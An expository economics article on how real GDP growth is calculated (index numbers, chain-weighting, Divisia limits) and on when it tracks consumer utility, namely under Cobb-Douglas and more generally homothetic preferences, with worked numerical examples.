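# Real GDP growth as a measure of technological transformation, and the Cobb-Douglas assumption of constant expenditure shares

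## What real GDP growth is, and why technological change makes it hard to read

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that an economy produces over a period, usually a quarter or a year. Real GDP is an index of the quantity of that output, with changes in the general price level removed. Governments and newspapers usually use "economic growth" to mean the yearly growth rate of real GDP. Historians use this rate to judge how fast the Industrial Revolution proceeded, and some forecasters use it to define how much artificial intelligence (AI) would have to change the world to count as transformative. Both uses assume that a very large change in technology would cause a very large change in real GDP growth. Whether it would depends on how growth is calculated. Real GDP growth is an average of the growth rates of many goods, weighted by each good's share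 of spending.

In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, Wentworth (2021) asked why US real GDP had grown only about sixfold since 1960. Wentworth had a laptop with automatic remote backup, music streaming, noise-cancelling earbuds, an internet connection and a smartphone that could give directions almost anywhere. Wentworth guessed that the equivalent of any one of these would have cost at least a hundred times an average person's annual income in 1960, if anyone could have supplied it at all. By that reckoning, real GDP should have grown by a factor of hundreds.

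The official multiple has since risen to seven. US output in 1960 was 3,500 billion in 2017 dollars, according to *Real Gross Domestic Product* (2025) from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Output over the four quarters to September 2026 was about 24,383 billion on the same basis, according to FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product* (2026). Growth therefore averaged roughly 3% a year for two-thirds of a century, partly because the population grew. Wentworth's comparison concerns what one person owns, so output per person is the fairer measure. FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for the United States* (2025) shows that it rose only about 3.5-fold between 1960 and 2024, which if anything makes the puzzle harder.

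### From spending to quantities

Nominal GDP values each period's output at that period's own prices. In the United States, it rose 54-fold, from $542 billion in 1960 to $29,298 billion in 2024, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* (2025). Real GDP rose about 6.7-fold over the same years, and higher prices account for the remaining factor of about eight.

Both measures count only final goods, meaning goods sold to their last user, to avoid counting the same output more than once. In an example from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the American accounts, a tyre plant sells tyres to a car plant. The price of the finished car already includes the tyres, so adding up every sale would count the tyres twice and the rubber in them three times. In 2007 the sales of all US industries came to 26.2 trillion dollars, while GDP was 14.5 trillion, according to BEA's *Fundamental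 Concepts* (2019). Machines and buildings that firms buy for long-term use also count as final goods, as part of investment. Business spending on research and development has been counted the same way since 2013.

Spending on a single good is its price times its quantity, and separating the two is easy. The trouble starts with the second good. BEA's *Estimating Methods* (2023), a handbook chapter on how the agency arrives at its figures, uses an economy that produces only fruit:

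| | Quantity | Price | Spending | Expenditure share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples, year 1 | 10 | 20 cents | 2 dollars | 40% |
| Oranges, year 1 | 30 | 10 cents | 3 dollars | 60% |
| Apples, year 2 | 20 | 25 cents | 5 dollars | 56% |
| Oranges, year 2 | 20 | 20 cents | 4 dollars | 44% |

Spending on apples rose by 150% because the quantity doubled and the price rose by 25%. Orange production fell by a third while the price doubled. Total spending rose by 80%, from 5 dollars to 9, but no one can observe how much of that increase was growth in overall quantity. The number of pieces of fruit was 40 in both years, but counting pieces treats an apple and an orange as equal, and buyers in year 1 paid twice as much for an apple as for an orange. To measure overall quantity, someone has to choose a method for combining the two goods.

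Statisticians rarely have counts of physical units, so for most components of GDP they divide spending by a deflator, the price index for that kind of good. If spending on a component is 14 dollars and its price index is 112, compared with 100 in the reference year, the real quantity is 14 divided by 1.12, or 12.50 dollars at reference-year prices. Quality improvements enter through the deflator. When a computer gets faster and its price stays the same, the deflator for computers should fall, which raises the measured quantity of computers.

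BEA obtains most of its detailed quantities by dividing nominal values by a price index. Wentworth therefore describes the procedure too strongly in writing that real GDP is not nominal GDP divided by inflation and that statisticians calculate it largely separately. The claim is partly right, though, because no single inflation rate exists beforehand. Individual prices move very differently, and the overall inflation rate comes out of the same averaging that produces the overall growth rate.

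### The weights

The rule for the averaging follows from holding prices still. Suppose quantities change a little and prices do not. The proportional change in the total value of output is then the sum of each good's price times the change in its quantity, divided by total spending. Multiply and divide each term by the good's quantity, and the sum becomes

g = σ₁g₁ + σ₂g₂ + … + σₙgₙ

where g is real growth, gᵢ is the growth rate of the quantity of good i, and σᵢ is the expenditure share of good i, the fraction of total spending that goes to it. The shares sum to one. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, takes this identity as the definition of real consumption growth and gives a simple case: if a good accounts for 20% of spending and its quantity rises by 1%, it adds 0.2 percentage points. The same rule covers real GDP once investment goods and the other final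 purchases join the list.

In year 1 of the fruit economy, apples account for 40% of spending and oranges for 60%. Using those shares as weights, the 100% increase in apples adds 40 percentage points to real growth and the 33% decrease in oranges subtracts 20, so real growth is 20%. With changes this large, the result depends on which year's shares are used, because apples' share of spending rises to 56% in year 2. Since 1996, BEA has addressed this problem with chain-weighting, which compares only adjacent periods, uses prices from both, and multiplies the period-to-period changes together.

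The identity explains much of the puzzle. Suppose a good absorbs 1% of spending, and its quantity grows a trillionfold over some decades while its share stays at 1% and nothing else changes. Each 1% increase in the good adds a hundredth of a percent to real GDP. Multiplying the quantity by a trillion takes about 2,800 successive increases of 1%, which together raise real GDP by about 32%. Even an improvement this large in one good can therefore leave the growth rate of real GDP almost unchanged. Real GDP would rise by much more if the good's share rose as it became abundant, and by less if the share fell.

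Wentworth concluded that real GDP growth mostly tracks the goods that technology has revolutionised least, because the revolutionised goods become cheap and lose their weight in the measure. The essay values all years' output at recent prices, a method the BEA had already abandoned. Wentworth acknowledges this and expects the conclusion to hold under the newer method, but it holds only in part. Chain-weighting counts a good's growth at the expenditure share the good had when the growth took place, so a later fall in that share does not erase the contribution.

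### What a price measures

Expenditure shares are calculated using prices, so whether they make good weights depends on what prices measure. Economists describe a person's preferences with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to bundles of goods the person prefers. Marginal utility is the extra utility from one more unit of a good. It normally falls as the quantity rises. For example, the first cup of coffee in a day is worth more to the drinker than the fifth.

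Suppose a coffee costs $4 and an apple $1, and one more coffee would give a shopper as much extra utility as six apples. The shopper does better by giving up four apples to buy the coffee. After a few such trades, the shopper has more coffee and fewer apples, so another coffee is worth less and another apple more. The trading stops when one more coffee is worth exactly four apples. The ratio of the prices then equals the ratio of the marginal utilities. Since every shopper faces the same prices, this holds for everyone who buys both goods, whatever their tastes. This result requires that people choose what suits them best and that no buyer is large enough to move the price. A buyer with market power pays less, relative to marginal utility, than this rule implies.

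That is the justification for share weights. People who receive a 1% increase in a good with a 20% share would willingly pay about 0.2% of total spending for it. This valuation applies to small changes. It ranks goods against each other but doesn't measure absolute satisfaction, and it can't be used to compare the value of an extra dollar's worth of food to a poor household with its value to a rich one.

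Over large changes, valuing goods at old prices is badly misleading in the opposite direction from the official figures. Wentworth supposes, as a conservative guess, that the price of a transistor has fallen by a factor of a trillion since 1960, so that the transistors on one modern chip would be worth billions of dollars at 1960 prices. But the 1960 price reflected what one more transistor was worth to buyers who had very few of them. The billionth transistor in a telephone is worth far less to its owner, who would never have paid a billion dollars for the telephone. The expected "factor of hundreds" has the same flaw. In an update to the essay, Wentworth conceded that GDP at 1960 prices would be no better a guide to utility than GDP at recent prices, though it might convey how strange the present would look to someone from 1960.

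### Output, welfare and technology

People arguing about GDP often mix up three questions: whether it measures output, whether it measures welfare, and whether it measures how fast technology is changing.

The national accounts are designed to measure output, and they do, but only what they count as production. A meal adds more to GDP when a restaurant cooks it than when a family does, because the accounts leave out housework and the care of relatives. They do include an estimate of the rent that homeowners would pay if they were tenants, so that GDP does not change when a tenant buys the house. Most government services have no market price, so BEA values them at what they cost to provide. These conventions are public, and they do little harm when GDP is used to follow an economy from one quarter to the next.

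The people who build national accounts do not recommend them as a measure of welfare. Simon Kuznets, who prepared the first official estimates of US national income, warned Congress in 1934 that a nation's welfare could "scarcely be inferred" from such estimates (quoted in International Panel on Social Progress [IPSP], 2026). The draft of the 2025 System of National Accounts, the UN standard for national statisticians, repeats the warning but acknowledges that people use GDP as an indicator of well-being anyway.

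Trammell, a researcher at the forecasting and data group Epoch AI, grants that GDP closely tracks prosperity between countries at one time, between good and bad years in one country, and between distant periods in one country's history. Trammell objects to using GDP to compare the different courses technology might take from here. If people knew which of two possible futures would have faster GDP growth by 2046, they should often hope for the other one, because a future with more new kinds of goods can be better to live in and still show slower growth. The argument relies on constructed examples, and Trammell declines to put probabilities on the possible futures. It does establish that the three correlations cannot show whether faster growth means a better future, because all of them could hold even if faster-growing futures were worse.

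Output can grow without better technology if there are more workers or more machines per worker. Economists therefore look to productivity, which compares output with the inputs used to produce it. In *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence’s Impact on Productivity Growth*, Sytsma (2025) divides growth in output per hour into three parts: better-skilled labour, more capital per worker, and a remainder called total factor productivity (TFP), the usual proxy for technological progress. Comparing the United States since 2023 with the 2010s, Sytsma finds that the biggest change was in capital, whose contribution rose from about 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year. The contribution of labour quality rose from about 0.2 to 0.4 points, and TFP improved only modestly. The comparison is descriptive and cannot show what AI caused.

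TFP has three weaknesses as a measure of technology. It can lag technological change by decades. Factories had electric motors by the 1890s, but US productivity growth did not pick up until the 1920s, after owners had rearranged their factories around the new source of power. TFP is also calculated from real output, so any oddity in how real GDP combines goods affects TFP too. Finally, the accounts record a faster chip at an unchanged price as a larger quantity of capital, so some technical progress can be counted as capital growth instead of TFP growth.

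### Two meanings of Cobb-Douglas

The simplest assumption about expenditure shares is that they never change. Consumers whose shares stay constant have Cobb-Douglas utility. With two goods, the function is U = x₁ᵃx₂ᵇ, where x₁ and x₂ are the quantities and the exponents a and b sum to one. A person with these preferences spends the fraction a of any budget on the first good and b on the second. If a is 0.3 and the first good is food, 30% of spending goes to food whether the person is rich or poor. When the price of food halves, the person buys twice as much and still spends 30%.

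The Cobb-Douglas function is named after Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas, who published it in 1928 as a description of production, Y = AKᵅL¹⁻ᵅ, in which Y is output, K capital, L labour and A the level of technology. In competitive markets the exponents are shares of income, with the fraction α going to owners of capital and the rest to workers. Economists often use this production version to calculate TFP. If α is one third, and in a year output grows by 3%, capital by 3% and labour by 1%, then capital accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth and labour for about 0.7, which leaves 1.3 points for A.

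When the question is whether real GDP growth tracks utility, Cobb-Douglas refers to consumers' preferences. A Cobb-Douglas utility function does not imply a Cobb-Douglas production function, or vice versa. For example, if households moved a large part of their spending from food to medical care over a century while wages remained two-thirds of national income, the production function would fit the data but the utility function would not.

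## How prices and quantities become a growth rate

Expenditure shares hardly change over a short period, so it matters little whether the weights come from the start or the end. But when prices change a lot, the choice of weights can largely determine the measured growth rate. *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* shows this with an economy that produces only apples and brass. Between year 0 and year 1, a new technique cuts the price of brass by 90% and people buy five times as much of it, while the price and quantity of apples stay the same.

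| | Price | Quantity | Spending | Expenditure share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples, year 0 | $1.00 | 3 | $3.00 | 50% |
| Brass, year 0 | $1.00 | 3 | $3.00 | 50% |
| Apples, year 1 | $1.00 | 3 | $3.00 | 67% |
| Brass, year 1 | $0.10 | 15 | $1.50 | 33% |

Nominal GDP falls from $6.00 to $4.50, even though people have as many apples as before and much more brass. To calculate real GDP, someone has to choose a set of prices. Output grows by a factor of 3 at year 0 prices, from $6.00 to $18.00, but by a factor of only 1.36 at year 1 prices, from $3.30 to $4.50.

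### Old prices, new prices and the averages between them

An index that values both years' output at the earlier year's prices is a Laspeyres index. An index that uses the later year's prices is a Paasche index. With p for prices, q for quantities and each sum running over all goods, the two growth factors are

Laspeyres = Σp₀q₁ / Σp₀q₀

Paasche = Σp₁q₁ / Σp₁q₀

The two growth rates differ because they weight brass differently. At year 0 prices, brass makes up half of the original output, so its 400% increase adds 200 percentage points to growth. At year 1 prices, the original three units of brass are worth 30 cents out of $3.30, or about 9%, so the same increase adds only 36 points.

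Measured growth is higher at old prices than at new ones when the goods whose output grows most also become relatively cheaper, because old prices give those goods more weight. The United Nations' *Measuring prices, volumes and productivity*, a chapter drafted for the 2025 System of National Accounts, treats this as the normal case, since buyers switch towards whatever has become cheaper. It can happen even when all prices rise. In BEA's fruit economy, the price of apples rose less than the price of oranges and apple output doubled, so growth is 20% at the first year's prices and 6% at the second's.

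Later prices can instead give higher growth than earlier prices when demand drives the changes in prices and quantities. Landefeld and Parker report in *BEA's Chain Indexes, Time Series, and Measures of Long-Term Economic Growth* that government purchases and their prices rose rapidly together during the American expansion that included the Korean War build-up. Later prices therefore gave the fastest-growing purchases more weight, which overstated growth.

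Neither the old nor the new set of prices is more correct. The Laspeyres index values the fifteenth unit of brass as highly as buyers valued the third. The Paasche index values the fourth unit as little as the fifteenth, although people would gladly have paid much more than ten cents for it. The Laspeyres index also doesn't return to its starting value when a change is reversed. If people forgot the new technique and the economy went back to its original state, the index would show output falling to 73% of its level before the reversal. Since the index had first shown output growing by a factor of 3, measured output would end up 2.2 times as large as at the start, although actual output would be the same.

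The Fisher index, which the American economist Irving Fisher championed, is the geometric mean of the two. Here it is the square root of 3.00 × 1.36, or about 2.02. Swapping the two years gives exactly the reciprocal, so growth from the first year to the second and back multiplies to 1. The Törnqvist index raises each good's growth factor to the power of that good's average share of expenditure in the two years, then multiplies the results. Apples contribute a factor of 1. Brass has an average share of 41.7%, so the index is 5 to the power of 0.417, or about 1.96.

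Index-number theorists call both superlative indices, because each exactly matches the change in utility for a family of utility functions that allow many patterns of substitution between goods. According to the United Nations chapter, the difference between them should be very small in practice, and even after a tenfold fall in price it is only about 3%. BEA prefers Fisher's because its price and quantity versions multiply to exactly the change in nominal spending. In the apples-and-brass economy, the Fisher quantity index of 2.02 times the Fisher price index of 0.37 gives 0.75, which is $4.50 divided by $6.00, while the two Törnqvist indices multiply to 0.749.

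### Falling computer prices and the base year

From around the Second World War until the mid-1990s, BEA used a fixed-base index, which values every year's output at the prices of one chosen year. Such an index uses earlier prices for years after the base year, as a Laspeyres index does, and later prices for years before it, as a Paasche index does. It therefore normally overstates growth after the base year and understates growth before it. BEA called this pattern substitution bias when it announced the switch to a new method in 1995.

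Computers made this a practical problem. In *Chain-weighting*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York article, Steindel reported that the price index for business purchases of office, computing and accounting machinery fell by an average of 11% a year between 1985 and 1995, while real purchases grew by 20.9% a year. BEA had moved its base year from 1972 to 1982 and then to 1987, and each move reduced the computer industry's share of real GDP and its contribution to growth. BEA estimated that the change from 1982 to 1987 prices alone lowered average measured growth for 1982–88 by 0.3 percentage points a year. For comparison, Steindel cited estimates that the decline in American saving had reduced annual growth in the 1980s by about half a percentage point, which economists considered a serious national problem.

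Steindel also described a case where the fixed-base method went wrong without any change in productivity. A factory makes widgets, which need the same materials and labour as computers. In 1987 computers cost more than widgets, but by 1995 they sell for the same price. If the factory switches to computers in 1995, its output sells for no more than before, but the fixed-base method records an increase in real GDP because it still uses 1987 prices.

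The bias also distorted comparisons between periods. Landefeld and Parker found in BEA's journal that fixed weights had made earlier post-war expansions look weaker than they were and the 1990s expansion look stronger. Together the two errors may have exaggerated the relative strength of the 1990s expansion by roughly one percentage point of annual growth. The old index also exaggerated the fall in output as the United States demobilised after the Second World War, because it valued defence equipment at much later prices instead of the low prices of the time.

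Some economists disliked the new method because it would lower recent growth. They believed that high technology was speeding up the economy, and that BEA was already undercounting growth by overstating inflation within individual industries. Steindel replied that there was little quantitative evidence of a general growth spurt, and that updating the base year from 1987 to 1992 would have lowered recent growth anyway. The complaint about overstated inflation was fair, but it concerned the price indices for particular goods, which no choice of weights can correct.

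### Chaining, link by link

To solve this, BEA adopted chain-weighting in 1996. To measure growth from 1960 to 1961, it calculates the growth factor twice, once with both years' output valued at 1960 prices and once at 1961 prices, and takes the geometric mean of the two. The result, called a Fisher index, is one link in the chain. The next link compares 1961 with 1962, using only the prices of those two years. Multiplying the links gives growth over any longer period.

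Steindel illustrated the effect with an economy that makes potato chips and computers. From 1977 to 1992, output of potato chips rises from 10,000 bags to 13,000, and the price of a bag rises from $2.00 to $3.50. Computer output doubles and the price of a computer halves every five years, so output rises from one to eight and the price falls from $10,000 to $1,250.

| Prices used | Growth of real GDP, 1977–1992 |
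|---|---|
| 1977 prices throughout | 253% |
| 1982 prices throughout | 142% |
| 1987 prices throughout | 82% |
| 1992 prices throughout | 53% |
| Simplified chain of five-year links | 108% |

The first link, from 1977 to 1982, shows growth of 40% at 1977 prices and 25% at 1982 prices, and Steindel takes the midpoint, 32.5%. The later links come to 27.2% and 23.3%. With geometric means, as in BEA's method, total growth is 107%. The fixed-base figures range from 53% to 253%. A statistician who moved the base year forward every five years would have had to revise past growth rates each time, but the links of a chain change only if better data arrive for those years.

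The components of GDP in chained dollars generally do not add up to the total, except in the reference year. BEA calculates real GDP in dollars by multiplying nominal GDP in the reference year by the chained quantity index, and it does the same separately for each component, such as consumption or investment. BEA's *Chained dollar estimates* warns users not to calculate components' shares of GDP from the results. For the expansion of 1954–57, Landefeld and Parker found that business equipment accounted for 6.2% of growth in chained 1992 dollars, but 10.1% with a 1955 reference point. The second figure is higher because equipment was relatively more expensive in the 1950s than in 1992.

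Official growth from 1960 to 1961 depends on the prices of those two years, not on 2017 prices, even though FRED reports US real GDP in 2017 dollars. The year 2017 only sets the unit of measurement. If BEA changed the reference year to 2022, every level in the series would change by the same proportion and every growth rate would stay the same.

### Which countries chain

Both the 1993 and 2008 editions of the System of National Accounts, the international standard, recommended that countries move from constant prices to chaining, according to an International Monetary Fund manual on quarterly accounts. In the United Nations draft of the 2025 edition, the preferred measure of growth from one year to the next is a Fisher index, with chaining for longer periods. Chained Laspeyres indices are an acceptable alternative, and statisticians can publish them sooner because they need no spending data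 for the current year.

Practice is more mixed, with about 80 of 197 economies reporting a chain-weighted method in the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). They include the United States, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy, Canada, South Korea and Russia. The entry is blank for China, India, Brazil, Indonesia and Mexico. A country with a blank entry does not necessarily use a single year's prices for its whole history, because some countries change the base year every few years and link the series. This removes the worst of the bias but still allows errors when prices change quickly between updates. Wentworth's impression that fixed prices are still standard in most places is therefore right or nearly right by number of countries, but wrong for most of the large rich economies, including the one the essay is about.

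### The limit of ever-shorter links

If one-year links are better than a single fifteen-year comparison, shorter links might be better still. Taken to the limit, this idea produces the Divisia index, named after the French economist François Divisia. At each instant t, the growth rate of the index is the share-weighted average of the growth rates of the goods:

d ln Q / dt = Σ σᵢ(t) × d ln qᵢ / dt

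Here Q is the index, qᵢ the quantity of good i and σᵢ(t) its expenditure share at that instant. This is the same averaging rule that defines real growth for small changes. Over an infinitely short period the shares do not change, so there is no ambiguity about whether to use old or new prices. Adding up the growth at every instant gives the total for a longer period.

Suppose the change in the apples-and-brass economy takes ten years instead of one, with the price of brass falling and its quantity rising at constant proportional rates. Comparing only the first and last years gives the same results as before, but linking ten annual comparisons brings the measures much closer together.

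| Links | Laspeyres | Paasche | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.00 | 1.36 | 2.02 |
| Ten | 2.04 | 1.87 | 1.95 |
| Continuous limit | 1.95 | 1.95 | 1.95 |

In the continuous case, spending on brass falls gradually from $3.00 to $1.50 over the decade, and its share of total spending falls from 50% to 33%, averaging 41.5%. Multiplying the natural logarithm of 5, which is 1.609, by 0.415 gives 0.668, the logarithm of 1.95. The Törnqvist index came close to this result in a single step because the average of the first and last shares, 41.7%, is close to the average over the whole decade.

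Statistical offices cannot compute a true Divisia index, because they do not observe prices and purchases at every instant. Annual data give one set of expenditure shares per year and do not show how the shares changed in between. The error from using annual data is tiny when prices and quantities move steadily, as in the example, but it can be larger when a price collapses within a single year.

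Shorter links are not always better. If prices swing up and down, errors from successive links can accumulate instead of cancelling, a problem known as chain drift. The United Nations draft recommends annual chaining because technological progress and rising incomes rarely reverse, but it rules out chaining quarterly or monthly data that still contain seasonal swings. The total can also depend on the path that prices and quantities take, not only on their starting and final values.

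### What survives of Wentworth's account

Chaining does not revalue past growth at recent prices, so Wentworth's argument does not apply to the US series as it stands. Wentworth also attributed the smoothness of the long-run growth curve to constant recalculation, which shifts attention to goods that technology has not revolutionised. The US series involves no such recalculation, so something else must explain its smoothness.

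A weaker version of the argument holds, and Wentworth came close to stating it in remarking that chaining lets one booming sector lift growth for a few years before falling prices reduce its weight. Suppose the brass revolution repeats, with the price falling tenfold and the quantity rising fivefold each time. Chained real GDP grows by a factor of 1.95 in the first round, 1.53 in the second, 1.28 in the third and 1.14 in the fourth, as brass's share of spending drops from a half to about 6%. Over the four rounds, the quantity of brass grows by a factor of 625, while real GDP grows by a factor of 313 at the original prices, 1.06 at the final prices and 4.3 with continuous chaining. The chained total never exceeds 5, however many more rounds follow.

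Commenters on the essay objected that this loss of weight is not a defect, because a collapse in production costs need not matter to anyone. Wine of the 2058 vintage is impossible to make today at any price and will suddenly be cheap in 2058, but nobody would call that a revolution. The importance of an increase in output depends, they argued, on how much people value having more of the good. If they still value additional units highly as output expands, the price cannot fall far relative to other goods, so the good keeps its weight. On this view, real GDP does record the electronics revolution, weighted by how much buyers valued it at the time.

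Wentworth answered that a price measures the value of one more unit at the quantities people already consume, which is a poor guide to how much they value the good as a whole. Wentworth had also meant something different by the original claim, namely that nobody could tell from the growth curve whether an electronics revolution had happened, because the curve would look almost the same either way. This was meant to hold at least where the price falls by more than consumption rises.

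The first half of the reply is sound, and the objectors accepted that share weights cannot measure the total benefit of a large change. The second half is too strong even for the essay's own example. The price of brass falls tenfold and consumption rises only fivefold, so the condition holds, yet the first round nearly doubles chained real GDP. The claim is right for the later rounds, when brass has become a small part of spending. Computers did not always meet the condition. In Steindel's figures for 1985–95, prices fell by 11% a year and real purchases rose by 20.9%, so business spending on this equipment grew by nearly 8% a year.

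## Constant expenditure shares: when real GDP growth equals growth in utility

A chained index correctly measures a large change only under some consumer preferences. The simplest are Cobb-Douglas preferences, under which consumers spend a constant share of their budget on each good. Growth in real consumption then equals growth in utility, even if a price falls by a factor of a trillion.

### Why the exponents are expenditure shares

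With two goods, the Cobb-Douglas utility function is

U = x₁ᵃx₂ᵇ, where a + b = 1

Raising x₁ by a small percentage raises U by a times that percentage. One more unit of good 1 is a proportional increase of 1/x₁, so it adds aU/x₁ to utility. This is the marginal utility of good 1, and the marginal utility of good 2 is bU/x₂. Shoppers adjust their purchases until the ratio of marginal utilities equals the ratio of prices:

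p₁/p₂ = (aU/x₁) / (bU/x₂) = ax₂ / bx₁

Multiplying both sides by x₁/x₂ gives

p₁x₁ / p₂x₂ = a / b

The left-hand side is spending on good 1 divided by spending on good 2. Since a and b sum to one, they must be the two expenditure shares. The shares don't depend on prices or the size of the budget, and the same steps work for any number of goods.

Diewert (2021), in *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory*, credits this result to the Russian economist Konüs and his co-author Byushgens. They used the Cobb-Douglas function to describe consumers in 1926, two years before Cobb and Douglas used it to describe production.

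Taking logarithms turns the utility function into ln U = a ln x₁ + b ln x₂. The growth rate of U is therefore a times the growth rate of good 1 plus b times the growth rate of good 2. That is the formula for real growth, because a and b are the expenditure shares. The weights stay the same at every moment, so adding up growth over any period gives

U(end) / U(start) = (growth factor of good 1)ᵃ × (growth factor of good 2)ᵇ

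Only the starting and final quantities matter. It makes no difference which good grew first or how prices moved in between.

### A tenfold fall in price and a trillionfold rise in quantity

Suppose the people in the apples-and-brass economy have Cobb-Douglas preferences with equal exponents and $6.00 to spend in each of the two years. When the price of brass falls by 90%, they buy ten times as much.

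| | Price | Quantity | Spending | Expenditure share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples, year 0 | $1.00 | 3 | $3.00 | 50% |
| Brass, year 0 | $1.00 | 3 | $3.00 | 50% |
| Apples, year 1 | $1.00 | 3 | $3.00 | 50% |
| Brass, year 1 | $0.10 | 30 | $3.00 | 50% |

Utility is the square root of apples times brass. It rises from √(3 × 3) = 3 to √(3 × 30) = 9.49, a factor of √10, or 3.16. At year 0 prices, output rises from $6.00 to $33.00, a factor of 5.5, which overstates the gain in utility. At year 1 prices, output rises from $3.30 to $6.00, a factor of 1.82, which understates the gain.

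If brass had stayed at $1.00, people would have needed 3.16 times their original budget, or $18.97, to be as well off as they were after its price fell. With that budget, they would have bought 9.49 units of each good.

The Fisher index, the geometric mean of 5.5 and 1.82, is also exactly √10, but only because the shares are equal. If brass had a constant share of 25%, utility would rise by a factor of 1.78, while a single Fisher comparison of the two years would give 2.05. Chaining the Fisher index over ten equal steps would reduce its figure to 1.78. The Törnqvist index gives the right answer in one step for any constant shares, because it uses the average of the two years' shares, which is the same as the share in each year.

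The earlier example of a good whose quantity rises a trillionfold shows how much the good's expenditure share matters. In the next table, that share is constant and the quantities of all other goods stay the same.

| Expenditure share | Growth factor at first-year prices | Growth factor of utility | Growth factor at last-year prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 billion | 1.32 | 1.01 |
| 5% | 50 billion | 3.98 | 1.05 |
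| 20% | 200 billion | 251 | 1.25 |

The utility column is a trillion raised to the power of the good's expenditure share. With a 1% share, it is 10 to the power of 0.12, or about 1.32, so a person with these preferences would be indifferent between a trillion times as much of that good and 32% more of everything. Spread evenly over sixty years, a 32% increase is about 0.46% growth a year. With a 5% share, the same trillionfold increase would add about 2.3% a year, which is most of the growth the United States has had since 1960.

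For people with these preferences, the modest figure for the 1% good is the correct measure of the benefit, however spectacular the technical achievement.

### Erdil's condition

In a 2021 comment on Wentworth's essay, Ege Erdil worked out when real GDP tracks utility over large changes. Erdil began with one person whose utility u depends on the quantities of n goods. Over a short time, the change in utility is the marginal utility of each good times the change in its quantity, added over all goods:

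du/dt = Σ uᵢ × dxᵢ/dt

Here uᵢ is the marginal utility of good i. The next step is to choose one good as the numeraire, the good in which all prices are expressed. Let m be the marginal utility of the numeraire. Since price ratios equal ratios of marginal utilities, the price of good i in units of the numeraire is uᵢ/m. Dividing the equation by m therefore replaces marginal utilities with prices:

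(du/dt) / m = Σ pᵢ × dxᵢ/dt

The right-hand side is the change in output at current prices. Dividing both sides by nominal GDP, N, also in units of the numeraire, gives the growth rate of real GDP:

g = (du/dt) / (N × m)

Over a short period N × m hardly changes, so real growth is proportional to the gain in utility. Real GDP is right locally in the sense that it measures how much of the numeraire people would have valued as much as the actual change in output.

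Over a long period, N × m can change a great deal. If it depends on the mix of goods people consume as well as on their utility u, the same gain in utility can produce different amounts of measured growth, depending on which goods brought it about. Erdil's condition for avoiding this is that N × m depends only on u. Total growth then depends only on where utility starts and ends.

Cobb-Douglas preferences meet the condition. Let good 1 be the numeraire, with exponent a. Spending on it is x₁, which is a fraction a of total spending N, so N = x₁/a. The marginal utility of good 1 is m = au/x₁. Therefore N × m = u, and real GDP grows at the same rate as utility.

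Erdil thought that only Cobb-Douglas preferences, up to a relabelling of the utility numbers, met the condition. A counterexample shows otherwise. Suppose a person's utility from x apples and y pears is

u = (√x + √y)²

With apples as the numeraire, m = (√x + √y)/√x and the price of a pear is √x/√y. Nominal GDP is x + y(√x/√y) = √x(√x + √y). Multiplying this by m gives (√x + √y)², which is again u. Erdil's condition therefore holds, even though the expenditure share of apples, √x/(√x + √y), falls as pears become more plentiful.

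Suppose the person has $6.00 and both fruits cost $1.00. The person buys three of each, and utility is 12. If the price of pears then falls to a third of a dollar, the person spends $1.50 on 1.5 apples and $4.50 on 13.5 pears, and utility is 24. Pears' share of spending has risen from 50% to 75%, and utility has doubled. Continuous chaining also gives a growth factor of exactly 2, while an index that kept both weights at 50% would give only 1.5.

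### The condition describes homothetic preferences

In both examples, a person's ranking of bundles does not change when all the bundles are multiplied by the same number. Someone who prefers three apples and one pear to one apple and three pears also prefers thirty apples and ten pears to ten apples and thirty pears. Economists call such preferences homothetic. At given prices, a richer person with homothetic preferences buys goods in the same proportions as a poorer person with the same preferences, but more of each. Erdil's condition holds for all homothetic preferences and for no others.

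The first half of the proof uses the fact that every homothetic ranking has a utility function U with constant returns to scale, meaning that k times as much of everything gives k times as much utility: U(kx) = kU(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to k, and then setting k to 1, gives Euler's theorem:

Σ xᵢUᵢ = U

Nominal GDP in units of the numeraire is Σ pᵢxᵢ, and each price is Uᵢ/m. So N × m = Σ xᵢUᵢ, which by Euler's theorem equals U. This is Erdil's condition. Trammell uses the same theorem to go directly from the definition of real growth to growth in utility:

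g = Σ pᵢxᵢgᵢ / Σ pᵢxᵢ = Σ Uᵢxᵢgᵢ / Σ Uᵢxᵢ = (dU/dt) / U

The first step writes out the expenditure shares, and the second replaces prices with marginal utilities. In the third, the numerator is the rate of change of utility, and the denominator equals U by Euler's theorem.

For the converse, suppose N × m depends only on utility. As before, N × m equals Σ xᵢuᵢ, which is how fast utility rises when the quantities of all goods grow in the same proportion. That rate therefore depends only on the person's current utility. If the person likes two bundles equally and we gradually scale both up in the same proportion, utility starts at the same level for both and rises at the same rate. The bundles remain equally good as they grow, which means the person's preferences are homothetic.

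Baqaee and Burstein (2021), in *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks*, call a version of this a well-known result. They measure welfare by equivalent variation, the change in a person's original budget that, at the original prices, would make them as well off as they are in the new situation. In the brass example, this is the increase from $6.00 to $18.97. Continuously chained real consumption always matches this measure if and only if preferences are homothetic and do not change over time.

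Cobb-Douglas preferences are therefore sufficient for real GDP to track utility, but not necessary. Whether a change in expenditure shares counts as evidence against real GDP depends on its cause. Chaining can still give exactly the right answer if shares change only because relative prices change, as in the example with pears. But if shares change because people get richer, preferences are not homothetic and the proof fails. Diewert points out that homothetic preferences would make demand for every good rise in proportion to income, which the evidence contradicts.

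The proof is about consumption, but GDP also includes investment, which benefits people later. Trammell extends the result to GDP by leaving aside government spending and trade and defining real GDP as what real consumption would be if people saved nothing. The proof also assumes continuous chaining, which published annual figures only approximate.

### Testing for homothetic preferences

Spending data can rule out unchanging homothetic preferences. If a person with such preferences chose the purchases in two periods, growth measured at the first period's prices must be at least as high as growth measured at the second period's. During the Korean War build-up, growth was higher at the later prices, so unchanging homothetic preferences could not explain the data, as expected when a government suddenly wants more weapons.

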